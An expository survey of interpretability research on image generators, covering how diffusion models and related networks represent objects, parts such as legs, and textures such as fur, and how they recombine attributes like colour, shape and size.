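One way to test whether a probe learns what a leg is from its labels is to train it on labels that contain no legs and see whether it can still find them. In *gen2seg*, Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash (2026) ran a version of this test for whole objects. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 to paint each object a different solid colour, using artificial scenes in which only furniture, household objects and cars had masks. They then tested it on photographs of people, animals and other things that had no masks in this training.

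Given one point on a large object, the network found the object's outline with a mean IoU of 57.6. SAM, a segmentation network trained on 1.1 billion masks of all kinds, scored 57.0. A similar network based on DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, scored 35.0. The largest masked autoencoder learned from images without captions and still scored 50.0, so this ability does not require captions. The generative networks did much worse on small objects, where Stable Diffusion scored 8.5 and SAM scored 56.9.

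The extra training cannot have taught the network the shape of an animal, because it included no animal masks. It did teach the network to treat each object as a unit, and this carried over to animals. The groupings were not easy to extract, though. When the researchers froze the masked autoencoder and trained only a linear layer at the end, its score on large objects fell from 50.0 to 19.6.

The results are much weaker for parts than for whole animals. Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash compared the regions in the network's output with masks of animals' parts, which were not used in training. For horses, the IoU was 17.8 with Stable Diffusion and 10.7 with the masked autoencoder, while SAM scored 26.2. Marking the whole horse every time would score 9.2, so there is some sign that Stable Diffusion separates the parts of a horse. Training it to paint whole objects in one colour may have suppressed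 distinctions between parts.

*Diffuse2Seg* (Hümmer, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) gets masks from a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion 2 with an empty prompt, using no labels or extra training. It uses the network's attention layers, where positions in the picture that belong to the same object tend to have strong connections.

The program places a grid of points on the picture and lets each point spread to the positions around it. It begins with a map f⁰ that is 1 at the chosen point and 0 everywhere else, and looks for the map *f* that minimises

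E = (1/p) Σᵢ (Σⱼ A_ij (f_j − f_i)²)^(p/2) + (λ/2) ‖f − f⁰‖²

The first term penalizes differences between strongly connected positions, so the point spreads easily within an object. Weak connections at the object's edge slow the spread. The second term keeps the map close to the starting point, and λ sets how strongly. The exponent *p*, which the researchers set to 1.6, controls how sharply the spread stops at edges. The program then merges similar maps. Strict merging leaves many small regions, such as parts, while looser merging produces whole objects.

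This method uses no probe or labels, so the regions can't be something a probe learned. But it finds only a minority of the regions people mark. Hümmer and colleagues measured average recall, the share of human-marked regions that the masks matched, averaged over stricter and looser definitions of a match. With up to 1,000 masks per picture, average recall was 20.7% on a varied collection of photographs and 13.6% on one that tests parts of common objects. The best previous method of the same kind, which used DINO, reached 16.4% and 9.3%.

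Training a separate segmentation network on these masks raised the figure for parts to 27.1%, above SAM's 18.1%. SAM remained well ahead on the varied photographs, with 60.8% against 43.5%. Diffuse2Seg also missed small objects, because the compressed picture contains too little detail, and it sometimes split large areas such as the sky by texture.

A mask of this kind shows that the generator treats one leg as a unit within one picture, but not that it represents legs in different pictures the same way, which generality requires. The horse probe is better evidence of that, since it learned from 30 photographs and then had to recognise legs in 30 new ones.

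### When one part carries information about the rest

The activations inside an accurate leg mask may also describe other parts of the picture, because attention layers let information from anywhere in the picture reach any position. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this happens. Metonymy is a figure of speech in which one thing stands for something connected with it, as "the crown" stands for a monarch.

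Their main test used photographs of birds with labels for the features of each part, such as red legs or a black bill. They trained linear probes to predict these features from the activations at each part. They then calculated part specificity, which is how much better the activations at a part predict that part's features than the activations at other parts do. If the activations at the wing predict the colour of the legs as well as those at the legs do, the specificity is zero.

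Low specificity could also reflect real patterns in birds, since a bird with a dark head often has dark wings. The researchers therefore compared two ways of isolating a part. In late masking, the network processes the whole picture, and the researchers then select the activations at the part. In early masking, the network processes each part separately, so no information can pass between parts. Any drop in specificity from early to late masking must come from information passing between parts.

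DINOv3, a later member of the DINO family, had a specificity of 0.070 with early masking and 0.019 with late masking. On photographs of faces, its specificity fell from 0.266 to 0.036. Every network the researchers could test both ways showed some leakage. The masked autoencoder, the closest to a generator, showed little leakage on birds (0.040 with early masking and 0.033 with late masking) but a lot on faces (0.241 and 0.061).

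Aniraj and colleagues did not test diffusion models, so how much they leak is uncertain. But diffusion models have attention layers, and Meng and colleagues noticed a related problem in SDXL. In some of its attention activations, a point on a horse's neck resembled the nearby background more than it resembled other parts of the neck. Most of the other activations did not have this problem.

The horse probe's masks can be correct despite leakage, because the probe still has to put the label "leg" in the right place. Some influence from the rest of the body is useful, since early masking would hide the trunk that distinguishes a leg from a fence post.

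The objection is more serious for claims about what the activations at a leg contain. A probe that uses them to predict that a leg is brown might be detecting the colour of the leg or the colour of the whole horse, which are usually the same. A brown horse with one white leg would separate these explanations. If the probe predicts brown at the white leg, or white at the other three, the activations don't describe that leg in particular.

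A researcher could also use the method of Chen and colleagues with a probe for legs, altering the activations at one of a horse's forelegs to move that leg forward. If the leg moves while the head, coat and other legs stay nearly the same, apart from any shift needed for balance, the generator can control that leg separately. If the horse changes breed or colour, the activations at the leg also helped to determine the rest of the animal, however accurately the probe outlined the leg.

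## Features found without a list of concepts

Most of the tests described so far started with a concept that people had already named, such as "leg". An annotator or a segmenter trained on labelled photographs outlined the legs, and the researchers compared the outlines with the generator's activations. Such tests can't find a grouping that people have no word for. Another approach is to group the activations by similarity before looking at the pictures in each group.

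### What an unlabelled denoiser groups together

Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for features without a list of concepts in their 2025 study of a denoiser trained on ImageNet. The network was a small U-Net with about 13 million weights and no attention layers. It learned from 1.2 million photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, without captions or class labels. Its middle block has 512 channels, each with a window of 84 by 84 pixels, larger than the whole picture.

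The researchers reduced each photograph to 512 numbers, one for each channel. They added noise to the photograph, averaged each channel's activation over all positions, and repeated this with new noise to reduce the effect of chance. A channel's number is above zero if its pattern occurs anywhere in the picture. Heavier noise made the numbers larger but hardly changed their proportions, so the numbers describe the photograph more than the noise.

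To measure how many channels a picture uses, they calculated the participation ratio:

PR = (Σᵢ aᵢ)² / (d Σᵢ aᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is the average activation of channel *i*, and *d* is the number of channels. If 128 of the 512 channels are equally active and the rest are zero, the ratio is 128/512 = 0.25. The ratio rose in the encoder blocks and fell sharply in the middle and decoder blocks. By the end of the middle block, the network used roughly 100 to 150 of its 512 channels for a photograph. Kadkhodaie and colleagues conclude that the encoder extracts many possible patterns from the noisy picture, and that the later blocks suppress those that contain mostly noise.

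The same ratio, calculated for one channel across about 50,000 photographs, measures how selective that channel is. The channels fell into two groups. Common channels respond to most photographs and seem to capture general properties such as brightness and the overall structure of the scene, although they are hard to interpret. Specialised channels respond to only a few photographs. Besides those for dog faces and left-right symmetry, they include channels for people, birds on branches, rectangular lattices and cylindrical objects that fill the frame. Some of these match ordinary nouns, but a list of labels would be unlikely to include the last one.

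The researchers tested what information the 512 numbers contain by generating pictures from them. At each step of generation, they adjusted the noisy picture until its 512 numbers matched those of a target photograph, then let the network remove some noise. They made eight pictures for each target, and these resembled it in content and overall layout, though small details moved around. This shows that the numbers contain a good deal of information about the scene. The test is weaker evidence that the network uses this information than switching off units in a GAN is, because adjusting the picture changes activations throughout the network, not only in the middle block.

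Finally, a clustering program sorted the photographs by their 512 numbers. It grouped dogs by pose rather than breed, and put similar cars in different clusters if they faced different ways. One cluster contained circular objects of many kinds, another athletes or dogs on grass, and another sea creatures against blue water. The clusters were well separated, with centres at least two standard deviations apart in all 100 pairs the researchers checked, whereas ImageNet's classes overlapped much more. When the program started from the centres of those classes, it moved away from them and again grouped the photographs by the general look of the scene.

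These clusters are evidence of abstraction because the pictures closest to a given photograph by this measure were similar to it in content, while those closest in raw pixels were not. A cluster of dogs in one pose, whatever their breed, also suggests the network has some general information about how a dog's body is arranged, which would help it place the legs.

But the abstractions differ from those a person labelling photographs would choose. Buckner counts pose and viewing angle as nuisance variation, which a network has to tolerate to recognise a chair. For a denoiser they can matter more than the type of object, because it has to restore every pixel, and a dog's pose is a much better guide to where its legs are than its breed is. A generator might therefore represent "four-legged body seen from the side" well without separating dogs from goats or legs from the rest of the body.

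### Splitting activations into sparse features

Clustering puts each photograph in one group, but a photograph contains many things. Single channels may not separate them either, since a network can represent a concept as a pattern across several units. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example with three units, in which the first and second together mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread". With 512 units there are 130,816 such pairs, so a network could represent many more concepts than it has units, which researchers call superposition. This works only if few concepts are present at a time, because a cat on a chair would activate all three units in the example and so signal bread as well.

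A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that tries to undo the packing. It takes the list of activations *h* at one position in the picture and converts it into a much longer list *z*, most of which is zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations:

ĥ = W z + b

Each column of the grid *W* is a direction in the generator's activations, and the number zᵢ gives the strength of direction *i*. The columns together form the dictionary. One common version, which He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, use, minimises this loss:

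L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed activations. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Nobody supplies any concepts, so the SAE learns whatever directions keep the loss low.

Suppose that a layer has only two activations, and that at a pony's leg they are *h* = (3, 4). The dictionary contains three directions of length 1, which a person might later name "leg" (1, 0), "fur" (0, 1) and "furry leg" (0.6, 0.8). With *b* = 0 and λ = 0.1, three ways of describing the pony's leg have these losses:

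| Active features | Rebuilt activations | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg at 3 | (3, 0) | 16 | 0.3 | 16.3 |
| Leg at 3 and fur at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Furry leg at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Training favors the last description because it needs only one feature. If the training pictures contain many furry legs, an SAE may therefore learn "furry leg" as a single feature, even if the generator represents legs and fur separately. Like the rotated factors in Locatello and colleagues' theorem, this description preserves all the information but divides it differently than a person would.

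### When layout and style take shape

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used 200,000 prompts to collect activations from three blocks at the start, middle and end of generation, and trained separate SAEs for each. Each SAE turned 1,280 activations into 5,120 features and had a fixed limit of either 10 or 20 active features at each position, instead of a penalty.

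To name the features, the researchers generated pictures from 40,000 other prompts and used existing recognition networks to outline and label the objects in them. A feature received an object's name if its active area overlapped the object's mask with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5, ten times the threshold for units in *GAN Dissection*. Many features can still share a name.

The researchers then used the named features to predict where each noun in a new prompt would appear in the finished picture. At the first of 50 steps, when the network's estimate of the picture shows nothing recognisable, predictions from the middle block had an average IoU of about 0.26. This is a rough match, and guessing that objects are near the centre would also score above zero. The predictions had almost stopped improving by the middle of generation, but the later features were more specific. In one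 picture, the predicted area for "church" eventually left out the doors and windows, which suggests that these had their own features.

To find out whether the features affect the picture, Tinaz and colleagues tried to force an object into one quarter of the frame. They added the object's feature directions to the activations in that quarter and subtracted them elsewhere. They tested ten objects, including a dog, a cat and a bird. In a separate experiment, they added features for a cartoon look, a painted look, or sea and sand to the whole picture:

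| Stage of generation | Object in the chosen quarter (chance is 25%) | Picture closer to the target style | Visible change (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, with 0 for identical pictures. The style results count even a slight increase in similarity to the target, so the 78% in the last row reflects very small changes in texture. The position results are more convincing. The early interventions used a strength setting ten times that of the middle ones, but the weaker setting was enough to distort pictures in the middle stage without moving the objects. In one case, adding the "book" feature turned a teacup into a book and left the original book where it was.

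If legs and fur follow the same order, a researcher would have to intervene early in generation to move a leg. Changing the coat should work better in the middle, after the animal's position is settled but while more than the finest texture can still change.

### Looking for fur and legs

Viacheslav Surkov and colleagues had already trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can draw a picture in a single step. According to Tinaz and colleagues, the features were highly interpretable. To name each feature, Surkov's team gave a few dozen pictures to a vision-language model, which takes pictures as input and answers in text. Changing single features also altered the pictures SDXL Turbo drew, according to He and colleagues.

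In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) used these SAEs to search in the opposite direction, from a concept to its features. For each of 20 concepts, such as "horses", the program outlines the object in generated pictures and ranks the features by how much more active they are on that object than on others. It then looks for the smallest set, up to 64 features, from which a linear classifier can find the object nearly as well as from the whole dictionary. Baker tested this set by suppressing it to remove the object and by adding it to insert the object into other pictures, and reports decent scores on both.

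A concept as familiar as a horse may therefore need dozens of features. The same search would work for legs if the program outlined legs instead of whole horses and the comparison pictures included fence posts and other animals' legs.

There is more evidence about hair and surfaces. *CASL* tested features for beards and other facial attributes in diffusion models that generate faces. It scored each feature by dividing the average change in the target attribute by the average change in unrelated ones. The ratio was 4.5 for smiling, 2.2 for beards and 1.1 for large noses. On average, the method therefore changed beards about twice as much as unrelated attributes, but changed noses only slightly more than unrelated attributes. A nose is a part with a shape and a position, so it may be a better guide to legs than a beard is, but one example of each is too few to establish a difference between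 parts and materials.

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 SAEs on two diffusion transformers, which are denoisers built mainly from attention layers. They tested single features on 1,000 cases covering colour, material, texture, local appearance, and local shape or state. To find a feature for "red dress", their program compares the words with image patches that strongly activate each feature. The full phrase tended to retrieve a feature for dresses in general, so the program can subtract the meaning of "dress" from the query to isolate the colour. A search for "furry leg" would probably have the same problem.

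The researchers then added the chosen feature's direction inside the outline of the target object. At best, a single feature achieved 86% of the improvement produced by a direction calculated from paired pictures with and without the change. That figure covers all five kinds of attribute and uses the best strength for each case. Stronger changes did not always help. In the dress example, doubling the strength brought the dress no closer to the target colour but nearly doubled the changes outside it.

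A dictionary of separate features may also represent limbs poorly, because a leg can bend through a continuous range of angles. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a method that looks for groups of a few dimensions instead of single directions. In vision models, one part of such a group represented a rabbit's ears and another part its face. When the company tracked a walking wolf, the activations within one group changed in step with the animal's movement. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a representation of a moving limb, but it concerns the animal's whole motion and does not show that a generator uses the representation to draw a limb.

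### How the method shapes the features

The angle of a leg also illustrates why features split. A small dictionary might have one feature for legs. A larger one could lower its error by replacing that feature with separate ones for straight, slightly bent and folded legs, and an even larger one might separate left from right. All three dictionaries could describe the same generator, so the number of leg features partly depends on the size of the SAE's dictionary.

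Astral Codex Ten notes that different teams mapped the same language model and got different dictionaries of features, and that features were often vaguer than their names. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection. An SAE for images also starts from random weights, so a leg feature that appears in only one of several training runs would be poor evidence that the generator has a unit of meaning for legs.

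SAEs also lose information. In Tinaz and colleagues' experiments, they accounted for 36% to 78% of the variation in the activations, so a generator may represent legs even if the dictionary has no leg feature. Some features seemed to be by-products of the method, since they were active only at corners or edges whatever the picture contained. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the SAE used these to reduce its error when it could not find enough meaningful features to fill its quota. Other features overlapped, with several responding to the same bowl of food. Accurate rebuilding does not guarantee a good dictionary either, since Xu and colleagues found some that rebuilt activations well but left many of their features almost unused.

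The results also depend on what the SAE is trained to reconstruct. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) tracked activations at six points during generation. Much of each activation is predictable from the previous point, so an ordinary SAE trained on the whole sequence uses many of its features to represent content that carries over. The researchers subtracted the predictable part and trained a second SAE on what remained. The second SAE accounted for 31% of the variation in the new content, compared with 18% for the ordinary SAE, but for only 47% of the variation in the original activations, compared with 58%. The ordinary SAE is therefore better for describing what is present, and the second is better for showing when something new appears.

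Naming a feature reintroduces human categories, because a person, a segmenter or a vision-language model has to decide what the pictures that activate it most strongly have in common, and may choose one of several correlated things. As He and colleagues point out, a smile changes the cheeks and eyes as well as the mouth, so strong activation on smiling faces does not show which of these a feature represents. Fur and legs are similarly correlated in pictures of animals.

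*CASL* tries to solve this with supervision. It trains an SAE without labels, then uses 1,000 real pictures to learn which combination of features produces a named change, such as a smile. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assigns part of the dictionary to each concept before training, but it applies this to the encoded prompt, not to activations inside the image generator. Both methods make features easier to name and control. But if researchers specify a smile in advance, finding it shows only that the information was available, as a successful probe would, and not that the generator would have separated smiles from other changes by itself.

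### The dispute over single neurons

SAEs are useful mainly if single neurons do not already have clear meanings. For years, the common view was that they do not. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces this view partly to a 2013 study of vision networks, in which single neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Later studies found neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity.

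In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped to establish that view, argued against it in the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". His main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a recognition network, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron, which researchers had often cited as an arbitrary mixture, detects V-shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way.

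Cammarata also found more than 100 neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. These neurons resemble the clusters in Kadkhodaie and colleagues' denoiser, which grouped dogs by pose and cars by direction, even though InceptionV1 learned from labels. To understand a difficult neuron, Cammarata advises describing it without using groups of nouns. Relying on nouns could explain some of the failures in *GAN Dissection*, which compared units with a list of mostly nouns.

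Cammarata accepts that a neuron in a language model can have several related meanings. One neuron responded to "iy", then also to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron with unrelated meanings on its two sides would therefore count as two poles with one job each.

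In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. He now puts the share with one main meaning at about 70%, based on a sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work a solid contribution but warns against directly comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures. The models, the tools and the standard for a good explanation all differ.

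Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of his examples still look like mixtures. This objection is serious because someone free to choose any description can find something in common among almost any set of pictures. In a fair test, researchers would choose the description first and then use it to predict how the neuron responds to new pictures. The V-shape explanation does reasonably well by that standard because it gives definite predictions about flames and round objects. Nanda also doubts that researchers can be sure they have found everything a neuron does, especially when it acts together with other neurons.

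Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that certain neurons in language models form as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. This weakens one of the main reasons for training an SAE, at least for the layers containing those neurons. But none of these results comes from an image generator, and the evidence from GANs is mixed. Some units in Liu and colleagues' GAN changed meaning from one group of pictures to another, and people could not agree on a description for most of the units in Bau and colleagues' living-room generator. Cammarata would presumably say that people could find better descriptions for many of those units.

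Even if every neuron in a horse generator had one clear meaning, there might be no neuron for "leg". The generator could draw a leg by combining neurons for upright edges, joints, short fur and the space beneath the body. Switching off one of these would also affect fence posts or flanks, so a researcher would have to change several together to remove only the legs.

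## What captions add, and how learned attributes are recombined

Most image generators people use today learned from captioned pictures, so words as well as pixels can shape their concepts. Captions also make recombination easier to test, because a person can ask for something the training pictures probably never showed, such as "a fur-covered chair with bird legs".

### How a word reaches part of a picture

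A text-to-image model passes the caption through a text encoder, a network that turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The encoder lets tokens influence one another, so the embedding of "legs" in "bird legs" differs from its embedding in "chair legs". The denoiser uses the embeddings in its cross-attention layers, where each position in the picture takes information from the words. At position *i*, token *j* gets the weight

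A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σₘ exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here q_i is a list of *d* numbers that the layer computes from the activations at position *i*, and k_j is a list of the same length that it computes from the embedding of token *j*. The sum runs over all the tokens, so the weights at each position add up to 1. The layer then adds Σⱼ A_ij v_j to the activations at position *i*, where v_j is the information from token *j*.

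Suppose the caption is "grey horse leg", and at a position low in the picture the three tokens score 0, 1 and 3 before the exponential. Their weights are then 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, so this position receives mostly information about legs. At a position on the flank, scores of 1, 3 and 0 would give "horse" a weight of 0.84 and "leg" a weight of 0.04.

Training adjusts these weights only to reduce the denoising error, and the word "leg" in a caption reduces that error only if it affects pixels where there might be a leg. The word can improve the estimate for a noisy pixel under a horse's belly, but the error would grow if it made the sky more leg-like. Over many pictures of black, white, straight and bent legs, training can associate the word with the leg's region of the image without anyone labeling that region.

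The region depends on the picture as well as the caption, because q_i comes from the picture. Cross-attention can send information about legs to the right place only if the activations there already differ from those at the trunk and the grass. Captions therefore probably sharpen and name groupings that the model forms partly from the pictures.

A model can combine attributes wrongly even when the prompt describes them correctly. Early versions of Stable Diffusion took their text encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. Tian, He and colleagues (2026) note in *DIFFCZSL* that such models can treat a phrase as a bag of words, ignoring word order. That would make "a fur-covered chair with bird legs" hard to tell from "a bird-covered chair with fur legs". They add that the look of an attribute, such as the ripeness of a banana, depends on the object. Fur on a chair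 has to follow the shape of the seat and arms instead of an animal's body.

### Longer captions and missing words

Early text-to-image models learned from text that came with pictures on web pages. A photograph of a horse might have the caption "Bay gelding for sale, Kentucky", which mentions no body parts. Developers later had vision-language models write new captions, which might describe the same photograph as "a brown horse with a glossy coat standing on short grass, its left foreleg slightly bent and white hair above its hooves". OpenAI's DALL·E 3 (2023) learned mostly from such captions.

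The longer caption names a part, a material and a pose, so it weakens the claim that nobody taught the model about legs or fur. The captioning model also learned from human-written text, so it passes on human ways of dividing up an animal. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) accept that dense captions can help but point out that these captions include only a small fraction of the possible combinations.

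Finished networks, such as Stable Diffusion and a masked autoencoder trained without captions, differ in much more than captions, so comparing them is a poor way to measure what text contributes. A fairer test keeps the pictures and the network the same and changes only the text. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) did this on a small scale by removing one word.

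Park and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, each labelled with its colour and shape. When prompted for a blue triangle, the model drew one. The researchers then trained further models after deleting "red" from the labels of some of the red triangles. The more labels they changed, the more slowly the models learned, and the triangles drawn for the prompt "blue triangle" went from blue to purple and finally to red. When the label omits "red", the model associates the colour with the word "triangle". Park and colleagues think this explains why a leading generator of the time drew a red strawberry when prompted for a yellow one.

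The same could happen with furniture. People rarely write "a chair with wooden legs", so a model may learn wooden legs as part of what "chair" means. A detailed caption that names the wood can help the model separate the two. On this evidence, captions may matter less for learning that pictures contain legs than for separating legs from the things they usually appear with.

### Three skills at once

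*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied recombination using pictures of a single shape. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which gives eight combinations. The model received three numbers in place of a caption, so a text encoder could not confuse the properties. The researchers trained it on large red circles and the three combinations that differ from them in one property, and held out the other four. The small blue triangle was the hardest of the four, because it differs from every training example in at least two properties.

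The model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the training data, but it was strongly biased towards red, the most common colour, until about the tenth. By about the 20th pass, it could draw the held-out blue shapes that differed from a training example in only one property. Around the 40th, it suddenly began to draw small blue triangles.

To score a picture, the researchers used classifiers to estimate the probability that each property was correct, then multiplied the three results. If all three skills are equally reliable, the scores are:

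| Reliability of each skill | Average of the three | All three correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.343 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.970 |

The score for the full combination is the product of the scores for three skills. If each skill works half the time, the model draws the full combination one time in eight. Raising each skill from 0.5 to 0.9 makes success almost six times as common. Some of the sudden improvement therefore comes from the scoring, and an average of the three skills rose more smoothly. But the product is the right score for recombination, because an image with one wrong attribute, such as a small red triangle, is not what the researchers asked for. Colour was also the last skill to develop, and it held back the combination until late in training.

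Okawa and colleagues add a simple model of the timing. Suppose that at every step a network has probability *p* of acquiring each missing skill, and that it never loses one. The probability that it has all *n* skills after *t* steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With *p* = 0.05, this probability reaches 0.9 after 45 steps for one skill, 66 for three and 89 for ten. Combinations of more skills appear later, but ten skills take only about twice as long as one.

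That calculation assumes that the network learns each skill independently. Liang, Fiete and Liu (2024), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?*, found signs that it may not. Each of their pictures contained one blurred spot whose horizontal and vertical positions varied independently. With 100 positions in each direction, a model that learned the directions separately would need roughly 200 examples, while one that learned every pair of positions would need about 10,000. They supplied horizontal positions in much finer steps than vertical ones, which should have made a model with separate skills better at horizontal placement. Instead, vertical placement was generally more accurate, and the model's representations of the two directions improved together. This evidence is indirect, because they inferred the link between the two skills from the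 pace of learning.

The training data can also prevent a model from learning attributes separately. In another of Okawa and colleagues' experiments, the label for small size appeared only with triangles. When the researchers asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. Further training on the missing combinations either did not correct the mistake or overwrote what the model had learned before.

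### Which attributes come first

Park and colleagues explained the order of learning with a quantity they call concept signal:

σᵢ = |∂G / ∂zᵢ|

Here zᵢ is the value of an attribute, such as size, and *G* is the process that turns attributes into a picture. The signal measures how much the pixels change when the attribute changes slightly. An attribute that changes many pixels has a large effect on the denoising error, so learning it reduces that error more.

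The researchers varied the strength of the colour and size signals. For a strong colour signal, they used vivid red and blue, with red, green and blue values centred on (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). For a weak one, they used greyish colours, (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). They varied the size signal by changing the difference in size between large and small circles. Each model trained on large red, large blue and small red circles, then had to generate small blue ones. The models learned an attribute faster when its two values looked more different.

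Before a model could draw the new combination, it drew something close to one of its training examples. When asked for a small blue circle, it drew a small red one if size had the stronger signal and a large blue one if colour did. A model whose training ends too early may therefore appear to have learned only the attribute with the stronger signal.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal

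Park and colleagues suspected that each model could separate size from colour before it responded correctly to the labels, because the models' mistakes changed direction abruptly during training. They used two methods to test this on copies of the models saved at different stages of training.

One method, overprompting, exaggerated the label. If the training label for blue was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), the researchers tried stronger values up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). The other changed the label's embedding inside the network:

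h′ = h + α h_blue − β h_large

Here *h* is the original embedding, h_blue and h_large are the parts of it that stand for "blue" and "large", and α and β set how much the formula strengthens blue and weakens large.

The researchers trained five copies of the model from different random starts. With ordinary labels, some drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, while others never did. With either method, all five could do it after about 6,000 steps. The researchers tried several strengths and kept the best result, which makes success easier. But none of the strengths worked on earlier copies of the model, so the methods could not make just any network draw small blue circles.

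In a third experiment, the researchers took the part of a fully trained model that processes labels and put it into earlier copies of that model. Copies saved after about the point in training when the other two methods began to work could then draw small blue circles. This suggests that training after that point mostly taught the models to connect the labels with an ability they already had.

The team found a similar gap with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, after holding out pictures of women wearing hats from training. After two million steps, the model still produced women without hats when prompted for women with hats. Changing the embedding produced women with hats from about 500,000 steps onwards.

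Given these results, a failed prompt is weak evidence that a generator lacks a concept. But the results come from small models and a handful of attributes, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts often involve relations or hierarchies, which their experiments did not cover. A leg's connection to a seat is one such relation.

### A fur-covered chair with bird legs

To draw this object, a generator has to draw a chair, cover it with fur, draw a bird's legs and attach them where the chair's own legs would go. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed 66% of the time. If drawing the bird's legs succeeded only 30% of the time and the other rates stayed the same, the figure would fall to 22%.

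Fur has a stronger concept signal than a bird's legs, because it changes nearly every pixel of the chair, while the thin legs change few. If Park and colleagues' results carry over to photographs, a model that has not trained long enough should draw a furry chair on ordinary wooden legs. Their experiment with deleted words suggests the same failure, because captions seldom mention a chair's wooden legs or a bird's scaly ones.

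If the generator draws wooden legs, a researcher could strengthen the part of the embedding that stands for "bird legs" and weaken the part for "wood". If the generator then drew bird legs, that would show it could already make the combination. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence that it couldn't, since the researcher might have adjusted the embedding in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount.

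### How many combinations a model needs

Two studies from 2026 suggest that success at recombining attributes depends largely on how many other attributes each one was paired with in training. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained models to draw coloured shapes and held out some of the combinations. They used about 15,000 pictures each time but varied the number of colours in which each shape appeared. With two colours per shape, the models got about 40% of the held-out combinations right. With four, they got between 59% and 100%, and with six or more they got all of them. Adding more pictures of combinations already in the training set did not consistently help.

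Photographs show fur on many things, including cats, coats, rugs and slippers. Bird legs appear almost only on birds, much as the small shapes in Okawa and colleagues' study were always triangles. A generator should therefore be more likely to learn fur as a separate attribute than to separate a bird's legs from the bird.

Jeong and colleagues found the same pattern with two objects, but drew a more pessimistic conclusion. In one experiment, every picture contained a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours. The researchers held out as many as 80 of the 100 colour pairs, at which point each colour had only two partners. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell as they held out more, though larger training sets helped. The models did best at combining colours, worse at combining a colour with a number of objects, and worst at combining a colour with a direction, such as the angle of one sphere from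 another. When the models had to draw two kinds of object that had never appeared together, they often drew only one.

Jeong and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of current diffusion models. They argue that earlier successes used single objects with continuously varying colours, which gave the models many in-between examples. Sethi and colleagues' results suggest the limitation is less severe for simple attributes, since their models recombined colours and shapes perfectly when each shape had appeared in enough colours. Even so, the attributes were not fully separate. In a model that also controlled size and colour, an unfamiliar position lowered the accuracy of familiar shapes from 100% to 32%.

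### Recombination in large generators

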